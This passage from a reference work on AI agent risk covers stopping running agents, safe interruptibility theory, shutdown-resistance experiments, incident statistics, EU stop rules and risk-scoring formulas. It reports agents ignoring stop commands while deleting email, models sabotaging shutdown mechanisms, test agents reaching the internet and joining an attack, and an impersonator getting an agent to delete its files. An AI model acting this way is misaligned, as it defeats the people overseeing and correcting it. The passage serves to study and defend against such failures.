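No single figure describes the check because the miss rate varies so much between tests. The 81% comes from testing an older model on unclear requests, where it is debatable which actions the user authorized. The 11% comes from plainly dangerous commands. Only the work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gives a before-and-after comparison, in which the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. That work used attacks designed to find failures, so its miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary use either.

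The check was far better than people at catching obvious dangers, at least. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands that the testers saw, and the testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different tasks.

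A check's value depends largely on what happens after it flags an action. In Yan's study, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and participants approved 46% of those requests. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that blocked such actions outright. With one agent, it reduced the number of malicious test runs that ended in an unauthorized action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Blocking is therefore a better default than asking when the rule is clear, as long as the user can deliberately overrule the block.

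Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automatic check would probably also let the agent delete the lease, because the user told it to delete old automated notices and nothing in the user's messages suggests that this one matters. The user knows that it matters, but would catch the mistake only if the request showed the attachment's name and the user was still reading requests carefully when it appeared.

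## Stopping an agent that is already running

If an agent deleting emails gets approval for a wrong deletion, it will usually go straight on to the next email. Someone who stops the agent in time may lose one email, such as one containing a lease, but keep the rest of the mailbox.

Stopping a running agent takes several steps, and it can fail at any of them. Someone with the authority to intervene has to notice the error and have a working way to send a stop command. The command has to reach the software that carries out the agent's actions. Actions already under way then have to finish or be cancelled, and any helper processes and scheduled jobs have to end. Finally, the agent's files and accounts have to be in a safe state.

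### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue wrote that she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and had told it, "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026) reports that the same workflow had gone well for weeks in a test inbox. But the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction to wait.

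The agent began deleting mail. Willison describes Yue's screenshot of the chat, in which she asked at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes a later message in which she told the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

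TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox. The smaller figure seems more likely, because a comment in the screenshot mentions a cutoff date and a list of mail to keep.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but she had tested the agent first, which many users don't do. The test couldn't expose this fault because the small inbox never triggered compaction.

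The screenshot doesn't show whether Yue's messages reached the model. The harness may have held them until the run ended, or it may have added them to the prompt and the model generated another command anyway. In either case, she was trying to stop the agent through the same channel she used to give it work.

Law professor Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* why killing the processes worked when the messages didn't. The harness is conventional software, so someone can halt it whatever the model generates. Revoking the agent's access to the mail account would probably have worked too, and Yue might have been able to do that from her phone.

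Afterward, the agent replied "I violated it" and promised it wouldn't happen again. The promise didn't change the harness or the agent's permissions, so it did nothing to prevent a repeat.

### Where a stop fails

Yue noticed the deletions within minutes because she was watching the chat, but no one is watching when a heartbeat starts a run at 3 a.m. Authorization drift can be hard to notice even for someone who is watching, though automatic monitoring may help. In one study Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

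People may notice a problem and still not stop it, even when the stop button is obvious. Perez reports that a man became trapped at the foot of a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

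The person on the scene may also lack the authority to stop the system. Perez imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account. But letting anyone give a stop command is also risky. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. A sensible compromise would be to let anyone nearby pause an agent but require proof of identity for any other command.

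Sometimes the people who can see the harm don't control the agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal security test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Only OpenAI could shut down the agents, and it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

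A stop command may not cancel what the agent has already begun, even if it arrives promptly. If the agent has sent a deletion request to another company's server, killing the agent's program won't recall the request. Stopping immediately can also do harm. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where operators follow a set shutdown sequence because stopping abruptly can cause the release they are trying to prevent. Similarly, an agent moving a mailbox to a new provider should probably finish copying the current message before it halts.

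Helper processes may keep running after the main agent stops. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, so closing the conversation would not necessarily have ended them. Yue avoided this problem by killing every process on the computer. Even then, a saved schedule could start a new run when someone restarts the program.

A halted system can still be dangerous. In 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut the locomotive down, but it had been supplying air to the brakes. As the air leaked out, the train rolled into the town, where the derailment and explosions killed 47 people. After stopping an agent, someone likewise has to check what depended on it, such as a website it left half-updated.

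### Why a learning agent may avoid interruption

Stopping an agent is less reliable if the agent has learned to avoid being stopped. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how this could happen in reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behavior to increase them.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. If each choice counts as one step, working outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers considered the outdoor work more important. A robot that could disable its off switch might also learn to do so because interruptions reduce its reward, even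 if it has no desire to survive.

Whether a system learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, Q-learning moves the estimate toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

while Sarsa moves it toward

r + γ × Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the actions available in the new situation, whichever one the agent takes next. It is called off-policy because it can learn the value of one way of behaving while following another. Sarsa is called on-policy because it uses the value of the action the agent does take next.

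Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary takeover that forces the agent to take a certain action, such as standing still. Q-learning still uses the best available action in its update, so the forced action doesn't make the preceding step look worse. Sarsa uses the forced action, so it learns lower values for situations where people tend to intervene.

They show the effect with an agent that can choose a steady option with a reward of 0.9 per step or a route with a reward of 1 per step. On the route, an operator can interrupt at every second step, which reduces the reward for that step to zero. With γ at 0.5, the route is worth 2 without interruptions, and the steady option is worth 1.8. If the interruptions take effect at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa then learns to choose the steady option, where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning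 continues to favor the route.

A small change fixes Sarsa. When someone interrupts the agent, the update uses an action the agent would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that both Q-learning and this modified Sarsa are "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run they learn to act as if nobody would interrupt them again.

The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so early in training the stop button can't work every time. The chance that it works must start below 100% and rise toward 100% over time. This may be acceptable in a simulation, but not for a robot working near people. The theory also doesn't address whether the agent halts in a safe state. Orseau and Armstrong note that if the interruption is scheduled, such as for an hour every night at 2 a.m., the agent should also prepare its unfinished work for it, and that this may need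 a completely different solution.

### How far the theory applies to language models

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while an agent is working, so Yue's attempts to stop her agent couldn't have taught it to avoid interruption in the way Orseau and Armstrong describe. The lost instruction is a much simpler explanation for what happened.

The theory is more relevant to training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, commonly with policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a model to make rewarded behavior more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple tests for learning agents, lists both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes solves the problem. If a developer cuts some training runs short and gives them no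 reward, the model could learn to favor actions that keep a run going. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but it doesn't show that any current model has learned to do so.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that when several agents are trained together, making each one interruptible may change the behavior they learn as a group.

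Language models sometimes interfere with shutdown in experiments. Perez describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues with 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was in the system prompt, whose standing instructions normally take priority over the user's messages.

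These results don't show that interruptions during training caused the behavior, because rewarding models for finishing tasks could have the same effect. Perez also cautions that the scenarios are artificial, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often such resistance happens in real use. In a benchmark of more realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of shutdown resistance was about 16%, among the lowest for the misbehaviors it covered.

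A stop that depends on the model's cooperation is unreliable. A separate control that halts the harness or revokes its credentials works even if the model has lost an instruction, never received the message to stop, or is acting to prevent a shutdown. The agent also must not be able to tamper with the control. An off switch on the same computer offers less protection if the agent has shell access and permission to change the program that runs the switch.

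### Changing a task partway through

People also interrupt agents to change a request, and then they want the work to continue. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced InterruptBench in April to test this. It covers three kinds of interruption, illustrated here with the inbox task:

- addition, where the user supplies a new requirement, such as keeping everything from an accountant
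- revision, where the user corrects a mistake, such as having named the wrong folder
- retraction, where the user drops a requirement, such as a limit on the size of attachments.

The researchers adapted 165 web tasks, including shopping, finding places on a map and managing code. They recorded how many actions an agent took on the original request, then replayed the run and inserted the user's new message 60% of the way through. They compared these runs with runs in which the agent never received the message, and judged both by the user's final request.

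These are the success rates for additions, calculated from the paper's task counts:

| Model | Received the new message | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 12% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 8% |

All six models used the new information, mostly within about ten actions of receiving it. For revisions, most models almost never succeeded without the correction. Opus succeeded more than half the time with it. Retractions made less difference to the success rate and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

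Even the best model failed on nearly half the tasks with additions. Some of these failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks, not the interruption. The comparison runs don't settle this, because they omitted the new information rather than giving the agent the complete request from the start. Newer models may do better.

An agent could get a perfect score on InterruptBench and still keep deleting email after receiving "STOP OPENCLAW", because every interruption in the benchmark adds information that the agent needs to finish its task, and none is an instruction to stop. The researchers also insert each message directly into the run, so the benchmark doesn't test for the delivery problem that may have caused Yue's messages to fail.

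A test of halting would have to count the actions an agent takes after the stop command, and check which helper processes are still running and whether the user can safely resume or undo the work. If a chat box is the only control, the software has to work out whether "don't do that" changes the task or ends it. A separate stop button removes this ambiguity, but only if it controls the harness rather than just sending the model another message.

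### What has stopped harmful AI systems

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone stops harmful AI systems. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance. Excluding cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213 incidents.

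In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in various ways:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

Most of these stops were much slower than the one Yue needed. Microsoft took its Tay chatbot offline within a day, and US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Only the 32 technical cutoffs, 13% of the stops, work inside the system in real time.

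The 80% figure is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm is less likely to be reported. A stop is also hard to distinguish from a later response. Perez counts Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after a fatal crash as a stop, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child.

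Perez also asked what was missing when nothing stopped the system. In 340 incidents, a means of stopping it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either someone lacked the legal or institutional authority to act (506 incidents) or the technology didn't exist (126). The split between those last two groups depends heavily on a decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks software can't reliably screen such content would count many of those cases as technical.

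For agentic systems, the pattern was reversed, and the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. Perez uses "agentic" broadly, for any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. The 30 cases include 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. The findings fit the view that autonomous systems often lack a working stop, but six cases are too few to show what is usually missing for agents that handle email or code.

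More autonomous systems were also stopped more often:

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 18% |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 23% |
| Agentic | 120 | 32% |

The difference remained after Perez accounted for the type of harm. The evidence doesn't show whether institutions are warier of autonomous systems or whether those systems are more dangerous. The difference may also arise because many autonomous systems are vehicles, and a regulator can suspend a self-driving car company's permit. A personal inbox agent has no such permit, so the higher rate may not apply to it.

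The autonomy labels are the study's least reliable descriptive labels. The two coders agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez then resolved their disagreements, and also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the coders had agreed and changed five. The broad finding that technical cutoffs are rare is more trustworthy than the smaller differences between groups.

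Perez found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the Grok chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of an AI system disabling its own off switch. The database covers incidents only up to May 2026, so it doesn't include the OpenAI agents' attack in July.

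### The EU's stop requirement

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to intervene or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. That procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The requirement appears in paragraph 4(e) of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

The reference to a safe state means the requirement calls for more than a simple off switch. A button that stopped an agent halfway through replacing a company's payroll records might not meet it. However, the obligation applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room to argue about what a particular system needs.

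The requirement does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

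An ordinary inbox agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't require its developer to provide a stop button, even after 2027. The article probably would cover an agent that used the same software to screen job applications.

Perez argues that the Act also leaves the hardest practical questions unanswered. Article 14 doesn't specify who may order a halt, what evidence they need or what happens if the stop fails. Another article requires organizations using a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk. But according to Perez, the Act gives no public authority the power to halt a running system directly.

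Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover stopping a system in operation. The others mostly cover suspending a service or withdrawing permission to use it. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone can halt it, including the services and computing infrastructure it uses. The inbox agent's mail provider, for example, might then have to offer a way to cut off the agent's access even when the user can't reach the computer it runs on.

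## How the dimensions together set the severity of an error

The severity of an error depends on the combination of trigger, number of steps, impact scope and interruptibility. For example, being slow to stop an agent matters little if its actions are easy to undo, and a permanent deletion matters less if the agent can make only one. A simple calculation shows how the dimensions combine.

### A formula for the damage

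The formula below is this reference's own illustration, not a published law:

D = min(w × (t_d + t_s), M) × h × u

D is the permanent damage that follows from one error, and "min" means the smaller of the two values in the brackets. The other terms are:

- w, the number of wrong actions per second that the error leads to
- t_d, the detection delay
- t_s, the stopping delay, from the moment someone notices the error until the agent halts
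- M, the largest number of wrong actions the agent's access allows
- h, the average harm from each wrong action if nobody undoes it
- u, the share of the wrong actions that nobody can undo.

The trigger mainly affects the detection delay. Multi-step execution affects w, since an agent that chains tool calls can repeat a mistake many times before anyone checks. Interruptibility determines t_s. Impact scope covers M, h and u.

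With an approval gate, one mistaken approval lets through one wrong action, and the two delays no longer add to the count.

The formula applies only once an error has happened. The chance of that rises with the number of steps, as in the compounding formula.

### The inbox at two deletions a second

Suppose an agent has lost an instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's did, and is permanently deleting two messages a second from an inbox of 10,000. Every deletion is wrong, so w is 2, and nobody can restore the messages, so u is 1.

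| Setup | Time until the agent stops | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | It never acts | 0 |
| Agent with an approval gate | It waits after every request | 1 for each mistaken approval |
| Watched run | 15 seconds | 30 |
| Heartbeat run at night | 7 hours | 10,000 |

Requiring approval for each deletion limits the loss to one message only if the user stops to think before approving the next one. If the user clicks "approve" every three seconds without thinking, the agent keeps deleting messages, at one every three seconds instead of two a second.

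Fifteen seconds is optimistic for the watched run. Yue was looking at the chat and still needed at least three minutes, enough time for 360 deletions at this rate.

The agent could make 50,400 deletions in the seven-hour night run, but it empties the inbox in 83 minutes. If it keeps to OpenClaw's default limits, with a ten-minute run every half hour, it deletes 1,200 messages per run and finishes just after four hours, still before the user wakes up.

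The best safeguard therefore depends on the setup. In the watched run, if the agent takes five of the 15 seconds to stop after being told to, a button that stops it instantly would save ten messages. At night the button wouldn't help, because nobody is awake to press it. A limit of 50 deletions per night would reduce the loss from 10,000 messages to 50. Shavit and colleagues also suggest making an agent "time out" until a person reviews its work and reauthorizes it. A time-out after five minutes would limit the loss to 600 messages, as long as the next heartbeat couldn't restart the agent.

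If the user did ask for a cleanup and the agent misjudges 1% of the messages, w falls to 0.02, and the agent loses about 100 messages that the user wanted over the whole inbox. But nobody is likely to notice within 15 seconds when 99 of every 100 deletions are correct. A lower error rate can lengthen the detection delay, so the terms are not independent.

### Adding a trash folder

Now suppose deleted messages stay in a trash folder for 30 days and the agent can't empty it. If the user restores the messages within that period, u drops to zero and so does the permanent loss, even after the night run.

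The trash folder also changes which error is most dangerous. Without it, the night run was by far the worst case. With it, the user will almost certainly restore the 10,000 messages, because an empty inbox is obvious the next morning. A single lease deleted through a mistaken approval leaves no visible gap, so the user may miss the deadline for restoring it, which makes this smallest error the most likely to be permanent.

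Recovery takes time and effort, which the formula leaves out. Restoring everything takes a few clicks, but if 9,900 of the deletions were correct, someone has to find the other 100. At five seconds per message, checking all 10,000 would take about 14 hours. PocketOS eventually got its database back, so its permanent data loss would be zero in the formula, even though its customers had serious problems that Saturday. A fuller formula would include the effort of repairing whatever people can recover and the harm caused by waiting for it.

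The PocketOS case also shows that speed sometimes hardly matters. The agent did all the damage with one request, so w and the delays did not affect it. Because h is an average, the formula gives the same harm for 30 lost newsletters as for 30 lost leases unless someone estimates the harm separately for each kind of message.

### A published scoring scheme

A bank with hundreds of agents is unlikely to know all these quantities for each one, and may have to rely on ratings. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a scheme for financial institutions. It rates an agent's potential impact (I) from 1 to 10 and its autonomy (A) from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The two ratings are multiplied and combined with a score for the agent's tools (T):

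R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

Each tool adds between 0.5 points to T, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer. T is capped at 20, so a long list of harmless tools can't push an agent into a high tier. R has a maximum of 38. Agents with an R of 28.5 or more go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the lowest.

The inbox agent shows how much this scheme compresses differences in harm. Suppose its impact rating is 4. A watched run has an autonomy rating of 2, because a person can intervene, and the night run has a 5. Multiplying impact by autonomy gives 8 and 20, so the night run rates 2.5 times as high, but it loses more than 300 times as many messages. Adding the trash folder makes the deletion tool reversible, which lowers its weight from 5 to 2.5 but lowers R by only one point. The agent's owner could also lower the impact rating,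 but the formula doesn't do so automatically.

The scheme also relies heavily on approval. With an autonomy rating of 1, R can't exceed 14, even with the highest impact and the most dangerous tools. Every agent whose actions all need approval therefore falls in the lowest tier, where Narayanan and Nagaraj require only checks on the distribution of its outputs. Such a light requirement is hard to justify when 86% of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command.

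The impact and autonomy ratings also overlap. Narayanan and Nagaraj illustrate an impact of 10 with an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation", so the lack of human confirmation raises the impact rating and counts again under autonomy.

### What multiplying ratings hides

In failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers have used for decades, a team rates each possible failure for severity, probability and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three numbers. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined how two hospital teams used the method to assess the handling of two antibiotics, and concluded that the multiplication is mathematically invalid.

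The ratings are ordinal, so they give an order but not a distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Multiplying the ratings can also give very different risks the same score. A failure rated 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detection scores 192, and so does one rated 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first score and 24 to the second.

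Multiplying impact by autonomy can also give the same score to agents with very different risks. An agent with an impact of 8 that needs approval for everything has the same product as one with an impact of 2 that is mostly unsupervised. One bad approval could be disastrous with the first agent, while the second might keep making small mistakes. The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which covers a cancer treatment called particle therapy, acknowledges that statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity for such scores, even though it uses them.

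The damage formula also multiplies its terms, but most of them are measurable quantities. For example, two messages a second for 15 seconds is 30 messages. Harm is harder to measure because someone has to express it in a common unit, such as money or hours of work.

NVIDIA, the chipmaker, includes time and detection in its scores. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe this formula, which runs from 1 to 64:

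Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Higher numbers for the last two terms mean that a hazard is harder to detect or predict. The formula suits agents better than multiplying impact by autonomy, because it distinguishes sudden, hidden, permanent harm from harm that people can foresee. But its severity part includes only duration and speed, not the amount of harm, so permanently losing one message would get the same severity as permanently losing 10,000.

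In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the safety organization SaferAI objects that NVIDIA doesn't make clear how it arrives at the individual ratings. NVIDIA's sample analysis supports this complaint, because it gives a disinformation hazard a score of 49, which no combination of the published ratings can produce. The number may be only a placeholder.

Another approach is to classify an agent by its worst rating. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent from 1 to 3 on each of 12 dimensions, including reversibility and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A single 3 makes the agent high risk, and so does a level 5 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. Low ratings on other dimensions therefore can't offset one serious danger, as they could in an average.

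The drawback is that very different agents end up in the same tier. An unattended agent that can only label mail is rated high risk, and so is one that can delete everything. Long-term memory alone is also scored 3, so most personal assistants would be rated high risk too. For a company deciding which agents need a closer look, this is a safer mistake than the one in Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme, but it does little to show which to examine first.

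### The argument against full autonomy

In all of these schemes that rate autonomy, more autonomy never lowers the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) defend that assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks arise, and that developers should not build fully autonomous agents.

One review of research, product marketing and news coverage examines how autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. For example, a language model can generate false statements at any level of autonomy, but if it also chooses tools, a false statement can lead it to choose the wrong one. Over many steps the errors can cascade, and with full autonomy there is no limit on where they lead. Actions that are safe individually may also combine in harmful ways that nobody foresaw.

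Mitchell and colleagues see "no clear benefit" in removing human control completely. They accept that a more autonomous agent can save time and help with more tasks, and that a robot might do dangerous work in a person's place, but they find these benefits in semi-autonomous systems too. They point to a false alarm in 1980, when US computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong.

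The argument is most convincing for an agent that can write and run its own code beyond preset limits. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can estimate what it can reach. Without that control, M in the damage formula has no reliable upper limit, and a long detection delay could be catastrophic.

A ban on "fully autonomous" agents could, however, cover many current products or none, depending on the definition. Mitchell and colleagues' table of levels puts any agent that creates and executes new code at the top, which would include a coding agent that asks a person before every command. Their text adds the condition about preset limits, which would exclude an agent in a secure sandbox. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) also oppose full autonomy in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, but they mean AI that can develop its own objectives without responsible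 human oversight. An inbox agent that runs at night with a fixed task and no shell fits neither description, although it is at Feng and colleagues' highest level. Lassiter and Bent write that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet.

The evidence that risk rises with autonomy is also mostly conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues don't compare rates of harm at different levels of autonomy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes a similar claim, that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a single malfunction, but the highest level on its autonomy scale includes the ability to acquire resources and create more agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that manage computer networks, has a design rule, which it describes as qualitative, that autonomy raises the severity of failures. Its agents also move from reading data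 to changing live systems as their autonomy rises. Both scales raise agency and autonomy together, so they can't show which of the two makes failures worse.

### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues respond to this debate by arguing that developers should match an agent's autonomy to the task. They recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires expertise and accountability. An agent that needs only occasional approval suits work with many low-stakes decisions, because an error does little harm and constant questions would waste the user's time.

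Safin and Balta argue that an agent should be able to do less as its autonomy rises, because people have fewer chances to correct its errors. Under their approach, an agent can have powerful tools with irreversible effects if a person triggers each step, or run almost unsupervised if it can only read. Their diagram of acceptable combinations of autonomy and capability is a sketch that isn't based on measurements. Shavit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to individual actions, arguing that an action people will review only afterward should be easier to reverse than one that needs approval first.

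In the damage formula, this means reducing M, h or u as the delays grow. For example, the inbox agent could be allowed to delete mail while the user is watching, but only to label it at night. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also links the effects of autonomy to access limits, task boundaries and ways of interrupting the agent.

This rebuts the claim that a more autonomous agent is always more dangerous than a less autonomous one, but not the narrower claim that removing supervision from the same agent, with the same tools and task, usually makes an error worse. The narrower claim follows from the formula, because less supervision lengthens the detection delay without shortening anything else in it. The main exception is work in which people's interventions do more harm than good. Both sides can be right, because Mitchell and colleagues mainly ask what happens when people give up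 control, while Feng and colleagues ask how to design the whole system.

Matching also depends on developers accepting less useful agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that broader access and less oversight make agents more efficient, so developers face pressure to expand access and reduce oversight at the same time.

Some evidence suggests that people don't supervise AI agents more closely on harder tasks. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users may both take on harder tasks and supervise less. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, but errors in them are often the hardest to spot.

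### Anthropic's scores for risk and autonomy

The same study provides the best available test of the two positions. Anthropic grouped similar tool calls and averaged Claude's 1-to-10 scores for autonomy and risk. A risk of 1 means that nothing would happen if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. These are some of the groups:

| Type of action | Autonomy | Risk |
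|---|---|---|
| System health checks during heartbeats | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Cryptocurrency trades for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Monitoring email and reporting urgent messages | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| Releasing fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Adding disguised code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

More autonomy does not always mean more risk, as the health checks and the chemicals show. A health check reads a status and changes almost nothing, while a mistake with metallic sodium can start a fire even if the agent is closely following instructions. In the last row, autonomy and risk are both high, though Anthropic suspects that many of those calls were security tests.

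However, the scores don't refute Mitchell and colleagues' central claim. Users may grant autonomy mainly where little can go wrong, which would produce low risk scores at high autonomy even if removing supervision made every task more dangerous. Anthropic also chose these examples because they were extreme on at least one scale, so the examples can't show how risk and autonomy are related overall. A better test would vary the supervision while keeping the agent, tasks and tools the same, and compare the damage.

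The ratings are rough. Claude used its general judgment instead of fixed criteria for each score, and Anthropic treats the results as comparisons, not precise measurements. For instance, trading cryptocurrency oddly rates as less risky than releasing a software fix, which developers can often reverse. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

A more basic problem is that each score describes one action, but some harm can be recognized only by combining information from several steps. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with agents that operate software through its screens, in tasks such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. The booking looks routine to anyone who doesn't know about the pacemaker. In one comparison, agents judged that they should stop in 29% to 45% of the harmful tasks when the relevant fact about the person was on the record in front of them, but in only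 2% to 14% when they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

Claude's access to the surrounding context may help with cases like the MRI scan, but the scores still can't show the combined effect of many actions. If an inbox agent deletes 10,000 unimportant-looking messages overnight, each deletion could get a low risk score, including the one that removes the lease.
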